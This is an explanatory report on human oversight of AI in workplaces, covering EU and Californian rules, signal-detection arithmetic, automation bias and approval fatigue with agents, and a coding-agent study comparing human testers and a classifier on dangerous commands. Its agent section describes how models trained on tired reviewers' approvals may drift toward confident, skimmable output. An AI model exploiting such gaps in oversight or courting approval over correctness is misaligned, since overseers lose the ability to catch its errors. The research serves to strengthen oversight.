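# Oversight of AI in daily work: users, their supervisors, and whether human checks succeed

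## Who oversees AI at work, and what the rules ask of them

Human oversight of AI at work means that people check what AI tools produce and step in when the tools go wrong. Hospitals use AI to read scans, banks use it to score loan applicants, employers use it to sort job applications, and office staff use it to draft, summarise and write code. All of these tools make mistakes, some of which harm people. The usual safeguard is that a person reads the output before acting on it, and someone more senior is responsible for how that person works.

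Human oversight of automation is older than modern AI. Aviation, nuclear power and industrial production have relied on people to monitor automated machinery for decades, and researchers have studied how well they do it for just as long. More workers now have this duty, and legislators have begun to write it into law.

### One head scan and the people around it

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital that uses AI to look for acute haemorrhage, or fresh bleeding, in head CT scans. The tool highlights suspect regions and estimates the probability of a bleed. A radiologist or emergency doctor reviews the flags, interprets the images and decides under time pressure whether to treat. The dangers are a missed bleed, a late diagnosis or unnecessary treatment.

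Two other people oversee this work. A senior radiologist audits decisions and looks for problems in the tool's output. A clinical safety officer watches for drift, a change in a model's accuracy over time that can occur when patients or scanners begin to differ from those in the training data. Software helps both by recording diagnoses for audit and flagging possible misdiagnoses.

The radiologist in this example is an operational user, a person who uses an AI tool in daily work and acts on, approves or corrects what it produces. The senior radiologist is a supervisor, the person answerable for how operational users work with the tool. A supervisor does not have to use the tool personally. If the radiologist rejects or changes what the tool proposed, her decision is an override. If she cannot settle a case, she needs an escalation path, a set route for passing a doubtful case or a fault to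 someone with more authority. The hospital is the deployer, the EU AI Act's word for an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority.

How much depends on the radiologist is determined by how the hospital sets up the tool. If no report leaves the department until she has read the scan and signed, she is "in the loop", meaning that nothing takes effect unless a person acts. The hospital could instead let the tool reorder the queue, putting suspected bleeds first, while a doctor monitors the order and corrects it where it looks wrong. That doctor is "on the loop", because the system proceeds unless a person steps in. A tired or busy doctor in the loop still has to sign and may do so without looking properly, whereas one on the loop may do nothing, which lets the tool's decision stand.

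### Layers of oversight

Computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers met at a seminar in the summer of 2025 and found that their fields had no common idea of what oversight involves. In a paper written after the seminar, Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Under this definition, one or more people monitor the system and its output, and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law call for it.

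This definition excludes much of what organisations might want to count as oversight. "Deliberate" means that somebody has to name the overseers, train them and give them a place in the organisation, so a colleague who happens to notice an error does not qualify. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe, so a hospital that collects every required signature but misses as many bleeds as before has no effective oversight.

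The framework has a task layer and an oversight layer. The task layer contains the job itself (finding the bleed), the AI system, any people who do the job with it, and the organisation around them, such as clinical protocols and IT systems. The oversight layer contains the same kinds of parts for checking that work, including goals, supporting software, staff, and rules on how much time the staff have and who is responsible for what. Gaube and colleagues argue that the oversight layer usually needs at least three layers of its own.

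Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects an error in an AI-generated report on one patient. Systemic oversight uses evidence from many cases to change the system or how people work with it. For example, a designer notices drift and retrains the model, or a senior radiologist's audits lead the department to change its reading routine. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. In the paper's example, a hospital compliance officer orders the model retrained based on patient reports.

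One person can hold roles in more than one of these layers. A radiologist who overrides a wrong flag is both a user of the tool and its real-time overseer, and if she reports a pattern of wrong flags, she also supplies information to the systemic layer. Many operational users have this double role, which is awkward because the tool is often meant to speed up the work of the same person who is supposed to slow down and check it.

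People in every layer follow the same cycle of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding, and intervening. The radiologist does this for a single case when she spots a false alarm, judges it a danger to the patient, and changes the report. Further up, safety officers follow trends on a dashboard and consider how much over- or under-treatment the errors could cause. A governance committee may then restrict the tool to certain patient groups, or the clinical lead may suspend it for the affected conditions and report the fault to the vendor.

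To monitor AI, overseers need access to the right information, and they must notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need what Gaube and colleagues call capability, which covers authority, skill and willingness to act. The intervention must also be feasible, given the time, effort and cost it demands.

All of this is a proposal that draws on earlier research and discussion. A template based on it was tried out in four fields: hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. This exposed some gaps. In the hiring case, for instance, the organisation had formally designated two overseers, and using the template revealed a risk that neither would take responsibility. The trials tested whether people could use the template but did not measure whether it helped overseers catch more errors.

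### Three aims, from easier to harder

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three things that effective oversight can achieve. The least demanding is handover, where a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. If the head-scan tool crashes, the radiologist reads the scan alone. She can see that the tool has failed, so she needs only enough awareness of the case to take over safely and enough skill to work without help.

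Detecting errors takes more effort from the reviewer because the tool keeps running while giving a wrong answer, often without warning. An error that produces no warning is called a silent error, and only active checking reveals it. The natural measure of success is the catch rate, the share of wrong AI outputs that a reviewer detects. It depends on how detectable the errors are and how well the reviewer can recognise them. Catching an error is useful only if the reviewer can then act on it.

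The most ambitious aim is synergy, where the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. This requires the radiologist to reject the AI's wrong flags and accept its correct ones. The false override rate, the share of correct AI outputs that a reviewer rejects, therefore matters as much as the catch rate. A reviewer who catches most mistakes but rejects many correct outputs can leave patients worse off than the tool alone would.

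Legislators in Europe and California have focused mainly on ensuring that someone can recognise a wrong AI output and refuse it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sorts AI systems by risk and applies its oversight duties to the high-risk ones. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists examples of these, including software that sorts CVs, credit scoring that can deny someone a loan, exam scoring, and AI in robot-assisted surgery. A chatbot that answers general questions from staff would not normally count as high-risk.

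The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops and supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider's share is in *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must supply the system in a form that enables the overseers to:

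- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor its operation for anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

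The Act specifies how many people must check the results of one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The EU or a member state can lift this requirement by law for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the double check disproportionate.

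*Article 26*, on the European Commission's site, sets out deployers' duties. Under paragraph 2, which contains the central duty, deployers must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must give them the necessary support. The paragraph does not limit how many cases one person may review in an hour or specify how a deployer should establish that a reviewer is competent, and paragraph 3 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. Other parts of the article cover keeping logs, notifying workers, suspending risky systems and reporting incidents.

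A duty this general is easy to satisfy on paper. An article from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, describes teams that point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. But a chart can show that the senior radiologist has authority over the radiologist without showing that either of them knows how the tool tends to fail.

Article 4, on AI literacy, applies much more widely than the high-risk rules because it covers providers and deployers of any AI system, including office chatbots. It originally required them to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, weakened this duty in July 2026. Organisations must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, taking into account their staff's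 knowledge and experience and the context of use, but they do not have to guarantee any specific level for any individual. The legislators reasoned that the stricter duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular. An employer could probably meet the new duty with a sensible training course, even if some staff still could not recognise a wrong answer afterwards.

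### When the European duties begin

The same regulation postponed the high-risk rules, most of which would otherwise have applied from 2 August 2026. The legislators said they did this because the technical standards that providers need were late, and so were the national authorities that have to enforce the rules.

| High-risk system | When Articles 14 and 26 begin to apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as CV sorting and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
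| Regulated products and their safety components, under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

If the head-scan tool is high-risk because it is part of a regulated medical product, the hospital has until August 2028 to comply. As of December 2026, only Article 4 of these three articles is binding.

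The exemption for older systems could matter a great deal in practice because it applies to the type and model. Once a provider has lawfully sold one unit before the deadline, later units of the same model are also exempt, as long as the design stays the same. On that reading, a private employer could buy a CV-sorting tool in 2029 and have no obligations under Article 26(2) if the tool first went on sale in 2027 and has not changed significantly since. Providers often revise AI products, which may limit how long the exemption lasts.

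Regulation 2026/1744 also takes machinery out of the ordinary high-risk regime. The Commission must add comparable requirements to the separate EU law on machinery by August 2028. The list of provisions it must carry over includes Article 14, so makers of AI-controlled machines will still have to design them for human oversight. The list omits Article 26 and has no counterpart to its requirement that deployers assign competent people to oversee the system.

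### Rules that start from the person affected

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example is a loan refusal that no human has looked at. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, where the law authorises it, or where the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

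Article 22 applies only to decisions that are "solely" automated, but it does not specify how much a human must contribute before a decision is no longer solely automated. An organisation that wants to avoid the article therefore has a good reason to involve an employee, but much less reason to care how carefully that employee reviews the decisions.

The EU is renegotiating parts of the GDPR. The Commission proposed changes to Article 22, but a first compromise draft among the member states appeared to drop them, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations. The member states agreed their common position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and will next negotiate with the Parliament and the Commission (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The existing Article 22 stays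 in force in the EU until those negotiations end. The United Kingdom, which inherited the GDPR, has already replaced the article with its own provisions (Eduverse, *Automated individual decision-making*).

California applies a similar idea to workplace discipline in SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026 and which takes effect on 1 July 2027. The law covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human judgement. According to the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on this software to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies primarily on the software's output must direct a human to corroborate the decision. If that person cannot corroborate it, or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output.

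If a warehouse's software rates a worker as too slow and recommends dismissal, a manager could corroborate this with the worker's evaluations, personnel file or output, or by interviewing witnesses. But the statute also allows the manager to rely on the data that the system itself used. If a faulty scanner lost half of the worker's records, checking the rating against the same incomplete records would appear to confirm it. A stricter June draft, which the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment analysed in *SB 947* (2026), required the human reviewer to carry out an independent investigation. The signed law also doesn't require the reviewer to have any particular competence or training, whereas the AI Act does.

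SB 947 is stronger on enforcement. The employer must tell the worker in writing that it relied primarily on an automated system for the decision and that a human reviewed and corroborated the output. The worker can request a description of the personal data used. In a legal dispute over the human check, if it is proven that the employer used such a system for the decision, the employer must show that it either did not rely primarily on the system or followed the rules. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. Parties to a collective agreement can opt out if the agreement explicitly waives the law and provides its own protection against algorithmic management.

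### What the rules leave open

Together, these laws require a person to be present, and the EU's also requires that person to have the competence, authority and technical means to refuse what the AI proposes. None of them sets a minimum share of AI errors that the person must catch, or expressly requires employers to measure that share. They also barely address several of the preconditions that Gaube and colleagues list for a successful intervention. A deployer can grant authority in a job description, but it is harder to ensure that the person is willing to use it. The "necessary support" in Article 26(2) might include enough time for each case, though the paragraph does not mention time.

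Gaube and colleagues argue that human oversight may fail because people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring and because productivity targets can reward staff for accepting AI outputs quickly. An organisation that appoints overseers without addressing these problems may create what they call an "illusion of control", in which the overseers are blamed for failures they had no real chance to prevent.

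The radiologist is again near the end of a long shift, and the tool has given a low probability of bleeding to a scan that contains a small bleed. The provider has designed the tool so that she can overrule and stop it, as Article 14 requires, and the hospital has assigned oversight to a trained person with authority, as Article 26(2) requires. Both are true whether she studies the image herself or glances at the score and signs, so they don't show how often a person in her position actually catches the error.

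## When a human check reduces errors: the theory

Whether the radiologist's check makes patients safer depends on how often the tool is wrong, how many of its errors she catches and how many of its correct outputs she rejects. These rejections are easy to overlook because a reviewer who overrules a machine looks diligent.

### Review as signal detection

Signal detection theory describes how people pick out a faint signal against background noise, as when a radar operator looks for an aircraft on a cluttered screen. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who check AI. The signal is an error in the AI's output, and the reviewer has to tell it apart from correct outputs that look odd.

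The theory separates a reviewer's sensitivity, meaning how well she can tell wrong outputs from correct ones, from her response bias, meaning how readily she reports an error on the evidence she has. If two doctors are equally good at reading scans, the more suspicious one will overrule the tool more often, catching more of its mistakes but also rejecting more of its correct answers. Langer and colleagues extend the theory to unfair outputs, but this requires somebody to choose a standard of fairness first, because otherwise nobody can tell which rankings from a CV-sorting tool, for example, are errors.

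Suppose that the AI is wrong in a share e of cases, and that the reviewer has a catch rate h and a false override rate f. She removes errors from a share h·e of all cases and adds errors to a share f·(1−e). Review therefore reduces the number of errors only if

h·e > f·(1−e).

The table applies this to 1,000 cases, with invented rates.

| AI error rate (e) | Catch rate (h) | False override rate (f) | Errors from the AI alone | Errors the reviewer misses | Correct outputs she spoils | Errors after review |
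|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 2% | 50 | 20 | 19 | 39 |
| 5% | 60% | 4% | 50 | 20 | 38 | 58 |
| 1% | 60% | 2% | 10 | 4 | about 20 | about 24 |

A reviewer who catches 60% of errors and wrongly rejects 2% of correct outputs is useful when the AI is wrong 5% of the time. In 1,000 outputs, she removes 30 of the 50 errors and adds 19, which leaves 39. If she wrongly rejects 4% instead, the total rises to 58, more than the 50 there would be without her. If the AI improves until it is wrong only 1% of the time, she does harm even at the original 2%, because she removes 6 of the 10 errors and adds about 20.

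The condition is equivalent to h/f > (1−e)/e, so the more accurate the AI is, the higher the ratio of catch rate to false override rate has to be. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, the catch rate has to be more than 19 times the false override rate. If it is wrong 1% of the time, the catch rate has to be more than 99 times as high, so even a reviewer who caught every error would add more errors than she removed if she wrongly rejected more than about 1% of the correct outputs.

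The reviewer could adapt by demanding stronger evidence before she rejects anything. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives a formula for the best threshold. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, she should reject an output only when the evidence is at least (1−e)/e times more probable for a wrong output than for a correct one. In the usual form of the theory, the evidence from correct and wrong outputs follows two overlapping bell curves of equal width. On that assumption, the reviewer in the first row of the table could reduce the total to about 35 errors by catching 45% of the AI's mistakes and rejecting 0.8% of its correct outputs. With the AI that errs 1% of the time, her best threshold is so strict that she catches only two of the ten errors, and a thousand reviews reduce the total from 10 errors to about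 9.

A falling catch rate is therefore hard to interpret on its own. The reviewer may have lost some of her ability to spot errors, or she may have sensibly become less willing to reject the output of an AI that is nearly always right. Overall accuracy can hide the same difference. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares two decision-support designs and argues that people can be equally accurate with both while weighing evidence differently and making different kinds of error.

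Separating ability from caution requires both h and f, and h is hard to measure when errors are rare. If a supervisor samples 200 outputs from an AI that is wrong 1% of the time, the sample will contain about two errors. A catch rate based on two errors can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends estimating sensitivity across several tests, with a small statistical correction for rates of exactly zero or one.

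### Unequal costs and other assumptions

The two kinds of mistake rarely cost the same. If the head-scan tool misses a bleed and the radiologist lets that stand, the patient may die. If she wrongly rejects a correct all-clear, the patient may only need a second scan. Let M be the cost of leaving an AI error in place and F the cost of spoiling a correct output. Review is then worthwhile if

h·e·M > f·(1−e)·F.

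With the 1% AI, the reviewer prevents 6 errors and causes about 20, so her review does more good than harm if leaving an AI error in place is more than 3.3 times as harmful as spoiling a correct output. That is probably true for acute bleeding, but much less obvious for a tool that sorts routine correspondence. At six catches per thousand cases, each catch also takes about 167 reviews, or five and a half hours at two minutes a review.

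The arithmetic also assumes that the reviewer corrects every error she catches. In practice, a doctor may correctly doubt the tool and then write down a different wrong diagnosis. If the reviewer corrects only two thirds of the errors she catches, the first example ends with 49 errors instead of 39, which removes nearly all the benefit. Another assumption, that every false override causes an error, makes review look worse than it is, because a doctor who rejects a correct output may look again and reach the right answer anyway.

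Each output must also be simply right or wrong. A CT flag roughly meets this condition, but a ten-page summary may contain forty correct statements and two false ones. The reviewer must then find the two false ones, and it makes more sense to count statements than documents.

The most doubtful assumption is that h stays the same when e falls.

### Why catch rates fall

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Bainbridge (1983), gives the classic reasons to expect people to get worse at supervising machines as the machines get better. It mainly covers process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge observed that designers automate because they consider the operator unreliable, and then leave the operator with whatever they could not automate. This usually includes watching the machine and taking over if it fails.

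Citing experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge argued that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, someone required to sign off on an AI output can do so without checking it.

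She also rejected artificially increasing the rate of computer failures to keep operators alert, because operators would stop trusting the system. Seeded errors are known mistakes that a supervisor places among real outputs to test reviewers. They are a milder version of this idea because the AI itself gets no worse.

Even an alert operator may be unable to judge a machine's decisions. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operators cannot check those decisions in real time. They can only ask whether the results look acceptable, and Bainbridge called this an impossible task.

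Of Bainbridge's arguments, the one about practice applies most directly to AI at work. Skills deteriorate without use, and people retrieve knowledge more easily when they use it often. Experienced operators who have spent years monitoring may have lost their skill by the time they have to take over, which happens when something has already gone wrong and more skill than usual is needed. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. She concluded that the most reliable systems might need the greatest investment in training, and proposed a short period of manual control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator.

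Some of this applies to office and hospital AI better than the rest. The half-hour limit for watching a quiet dial does not apply directly to a radiologist who opens and reads every scan. But she does face rare errors. If she reads 50 scans a day with a tool that is wrong 1% of the time, she sees one wrong output every two days on average. She also gets less practice at reading without help, though only workplace trials can show how much skill she loses.

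Bainbridge's remedies may have problems of their own. She described how a solution can make the problem worse, and *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) applies this idea to the standard methods of human factors engineering, including training and procedures.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the existing experiments and found that complacency, or too little monitoring of an automated system, occurs when people's manual tasks compete with the automated task for attention. It affected experts as well as novices, and practice alone did not overcome it. Automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals, led people both to overlook problems that the system had failed to flag and to follow its advice when the advice was wrong. Parasuraman and Manzey traced both complacency and automation bias largely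 to attention, which would explain why telling people to be careful has so little effect.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This is a problem for Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias. A radiologist can know about automation bias and still check a result too quickly because more scans are waiting. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also point out that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between providers and deployers. Deployers control the workload, which matters a great deal in Parasuraman and Manzey's account.

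Their verdict on training may be too broad. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, cite research suggesting that people become better at spotting a system's errors if their training exposes them to such errors. Unlike a warning about bias, this training shows people what the mistakes look like. In signal detection terms, it could raise their sensitivity, whereas a warning might only make them more suspicious of everything.

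### Why agents make review harder

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching files, writing code and running it, with little or no human direction between them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) sum up their argument in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* as "oversight degrades the overseer". They claim that one of Bainbridge's ironies applies to agents: the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it matters most.

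The person using an agent has a goal of her own and must also authorise the agent's actions, judge whether they are safe and foresee their consequences. The agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than she can read them. After repeated requests for permission, she begins to approve them without paying close attention, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. They cite research on experienced software developers who coped by taking shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, or assuming code was correct because it had passed its tests.

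A reviewer faces a different error rate depending on whether she reviews single steps or finished tasks. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps per task and each step has an independent 1% chance of being wrong. A person who approves every step sees 99 good requests for each bad one, so her catch rate needs to be 99 times her false override rate. A person who reviews finished tasks finds something wrong in 18% of them, so her catch rate needs to be only about 4.5 times her false override rate. This gives some support to Mitchell and colleagues' suggestion that agents should complete a logical unit of work and present it for review as a whole. However, a batch takes longer to read, which may lower h, and the agent may already have done something irreversible before the review.

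Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often treat human approval as a sign that an agent has done well, and may train later versions on it. A tired user approves whatever sounds fluent. If training rewards those approvals, the next version will tend to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, and its users will scrutinise it even less. Developers can cause this unintentionally whenever they measure approval as a stand-in for correct work.

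Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while it is still working, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt. The second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They reply that these help but still require attention, which is scarce, and that explanations can create unearned trust. The third is that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that rules already require oversight, and that training on the preferences of worn-out reviewers could make alignment worse.

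The argument about workload is convincing, and it follows from how people use agents today. The claim of lasting decline has weaker support. Much of the evidence comes from users' own accounts and studies of other kinds of AI use, including early findings on brain activity during essay writing. This evidence does not measure whether people catch fewer errors after a year of overseeing agents, so the feedback loop is still a hypothesis.

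### What a reviewer needs in order to succeed

Sterz and colleagues approached the problem from the opposite direction by asking what must be true of a person for her oversight to work. They propose four conditions:

- causal power, meaning that she can actually change what the system does or what follows from it;
- epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough about the situation, including which risks exist and what would reduce them;
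- self-control, meaning that she can decide on an action and carry it through;
- fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk.

Each of these can be missing. A loan officer may have a button for rejecting the AI's score, but the bank's software ignores it. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option. A radiologist with ten seconds per scan lacks epistemic access, even if she knows the subject well. Someone watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles on a dull night may lack self-control because she can't keep her mind on the task.

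Reviewers' intentions often fail because their duties conflict. Sterz and colleagues give the example of an HR manager who uses AI to choose candidates for interview and must also correct any unfairness in its rankings. Her duties conflict if she can correct the unfairness only by inviting people who look less suitable. Holding a reviewer accountable by asking her to justify her decisions may make her more careful, but if she must file a report every time she overrides the system, she may let a bad output stand to avoid the paperwork.

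These conditions help explain the numbers in the signal detection model. Poor epistemic access lowers sensitivity, and mixed intentions can shift the threshold for rejecting an output. Without causal power, catching an error has no effect. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge or power is enough, because that varies with the setting. The conditions can help a supervisor work out why a check is failing, but not how many errors it will catch. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) reached compatible conclusions through design workshops and added advice from research on work design, such as giving people a role in which they can develop mastery and see their contribution as meaningful.

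### The case against relying on oversight

If the conditions are this demanding, laws that require human oversight may do harm by creating false confidence. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and argued that they rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He also argued that such policies legitimise flawed systems. For example, a welfare agency can defend software that makes bad decisions by saying that a caseworker has the final word, which draws attention away from whether the agency should use the software at all. Green would require an agency, before it introduces an algorithm, to justify using it and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

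Sterz and colleagues reply that the record is mixed. In some studies, operators did identify errors by automated systems, and researchers have learned more about what helps them do so. These findings show that people can sometimes oversee algorithms, but they do not meet Green's demand for evidence, because success in one setting does not show that a particular caseworker will succeed with a particular tool.

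Another reply is that people can be useful for more than catching errors. The legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price identified eight roles that a human in the loop may have, according to a summary by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme. One includes correcting errors, and another is making a system more resilient by limiting the damage from bad outcomes. A caseworker who rarely spots a wrong decision could still keep paying benefits when the software crashes. But an organisation that wants her for this purpose should say so and not count her as a safeguard against wrong decisions.

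In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish examined what happens to the human operator after a complex automated system fails. She compared the operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. While a car's crumple zone protects the people inside, a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human, who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over.

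Sterz and colleagues' account suggests why this is unjust. They argue that moral responsibility comes from having causal power, epistemic access and self-control together, so a reviewer who lacks any of them is not responsible for the error she failed to stop, even though she signed the document. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses signal detection theory to calculate how much responsibility a person has when a classifier assists her.

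Overseers seem to sense the problem themselves. *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable about a drone crash, and less causally connected to it, than those who had one. This finding concerns how overseers see their own part and is little evidence of whether courts or employers would agree.

One argument for naming a responsible person is that people pay more attention when they know they will have to answer for the result. That is plausible for a radiologist who has enough time and information to find the error. If she has neither, the threat of blame cannot help her find more errors, although it may lead her to reject more outputs to protect herself.

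### Three calculations for supervisors

If a second reviewer is added, and each reviewer independently misses 40% of errors, both will miss only 16% (0.4 × 0.4). Whether the second reviewer helps depends on what happens when the two disagree. The table uses the 1,000 cases from the first example, with an AI that is wrong 5% of the time and reviewers who each wrongly reject 2% of correct outputs. The last column counts a loss of 10 units for each AI error left in place and 1 unit for each correct output spoiled.

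| Arrangement | AI errors left | Correct outputs spoiled | Total errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 50 | 0 | 50 | 500 |
| One reviewer | 20 | 19 | 39 | 219 |
| Two reviewers, either can reject | 8 | 38 | 46 | 118 |
| Two reviewers, both must reject | 32 | fewer than 1 | 32 | 320 |

Letting either of two people reject an output leads to more errors in total than using one reviewer, but it does the least harm overall when missed errors are much more harmful than wrongful rejections. A supervisor who adds a second check needs to decide which of these mistakes she is trying to avoid.

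Two colleagues who see the same AI answer, had the same training and each know that the other will check are also likely to miss many of the same errors. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, both miss 28% of errors, compared with 16% if their misses were independent. If the correlation is 1, the second reviewer catches none of the errors the first missed.

Hiding the AI's answer removes only part of this overlap. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) used over 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets to simulate a person and an AI judging each case separately, with a second person breaking ties. The tie-breakers, who had not seen the AI's answer, sided with the AI in 71% of ties where it was right, but against it in only 47% of ties where it was wrong. If human mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, the tie-breakers would have been right about equally often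 in both situations, so cases that mislead the AI evidently tend to mislead people too.

In all ten datasets, the arrangement was still more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. This was mainly because the AI was right 77% of the time and people often ignored its correct advice. When the AI was wrong, the arrangement did worse than showing people the advice. It also needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. Berger and colleagues suggest giving the second person's role to senior staff, who would then spend their time on the disputed cases.

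Robotics researchers estimate how many systems one person can watch with a formula called fan-out. It adds the time a system can run unattended to the time it then needs from a person, and divides the total by the time it needs from the person. An agent that works alone for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of help has a fan-out of 15 ÷ 3 = 5, so one person could in theory run five of them. That person would have no slack, and if two agents needed help at once, one would have to wait.

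The formula works for systems that visibly stop or ask for help. It leaves out the time needed to find silent errors, which produce no request. If the person also spends 4 minutes checking each stretch of unattended work, every cycle takes 7 minutes of her time and the fan-out falls to 19 ÷ 7, or about 2.7, so she can properly supervise only two agents. A manager who assigns her five leaves her no time to look for silent errors.

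**When to escalate.** A user should pass a case to someone senior when the probability of an error multiplied by the loss it would cause exceeds the cost of the senior review. If a wrong loan decision costs a bank $2,000 and a senior review costs $40, the user should escalate whenever they think the chance of an error is above 2%. If the senior reviewer corrects only 80% of errors, the threshold rises to 2.5%.

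A user who doubts an output can escalate it instead of accepting it or rejecting work that may be correct. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, cancelling or delaying the work when no written rule is broken counts as a false alarm, and the person should instead escalate the matter to whoever has the authority to decide.

The rule depends on the user's own estimate of the probability, which will be low for silent errors that look like good work. It also assumes that she weighs the consequences for the organisation and not for herself. If escalating a case makes her miss a productivity target while the bank bears the $2,000 loss, she has a reason to wait until she thinks the probability that something is wrong is far above 2%.

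## Experiments on catching AI mistakes

A reviewer's catch rate is hard to measure in ordinary work because nobody has a list of the wrong outputs. Experimenters get around this by giving people AI output with known errors. Some plant the errors, while others use mistakes that a real model made on questions with an established answer. These real mistakes are closer to what people meet at work but harder to control.

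People who give the same wrong answer as an AI might have made that mistake without it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, asked 13 family doctors in Spain to diagnose simulated patients in 260 voice consultations. The doctors could see an AI assistant's suggestions in some consultations, while in the others the assistant ran hidden in the background. When the assistant's suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time. Doctors who could not see it still gave that diagnosis 38.8% of the time, presumably because the cases were hard for both people and software. The 17-percentage-point difference may be automation bias, but with so few doctors it may also be chance.

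Most experiments therefore need to compare participants with people who received correct advice or no advice, or compare the same people's answers before and after they saw the AI's. This comparison is less necessary when the error is so obvious that almost anyone who looked at it properly would reject it.

### Approving a coding agent's commands

Coding agents often ask for the user's permission before they run a command on her computer. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested before making an automated check the default in its own coding agent how well these requests protect people. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which a research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding session, in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

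Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it. Testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. The automated check, a classifier that assesses each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

Anthropic also gives the number of cases in which only the person or only the classifier caught the danger. The other two numbers in this table follow by subtraction.

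| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier let it through |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The classifier caught 937 commands and let 116 through. The testers caught 6 of those 116, so the testers and the classifier would have caught 943 together if either could have stopped a command. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that got past the classifier were apparently harder for people to recognise too.

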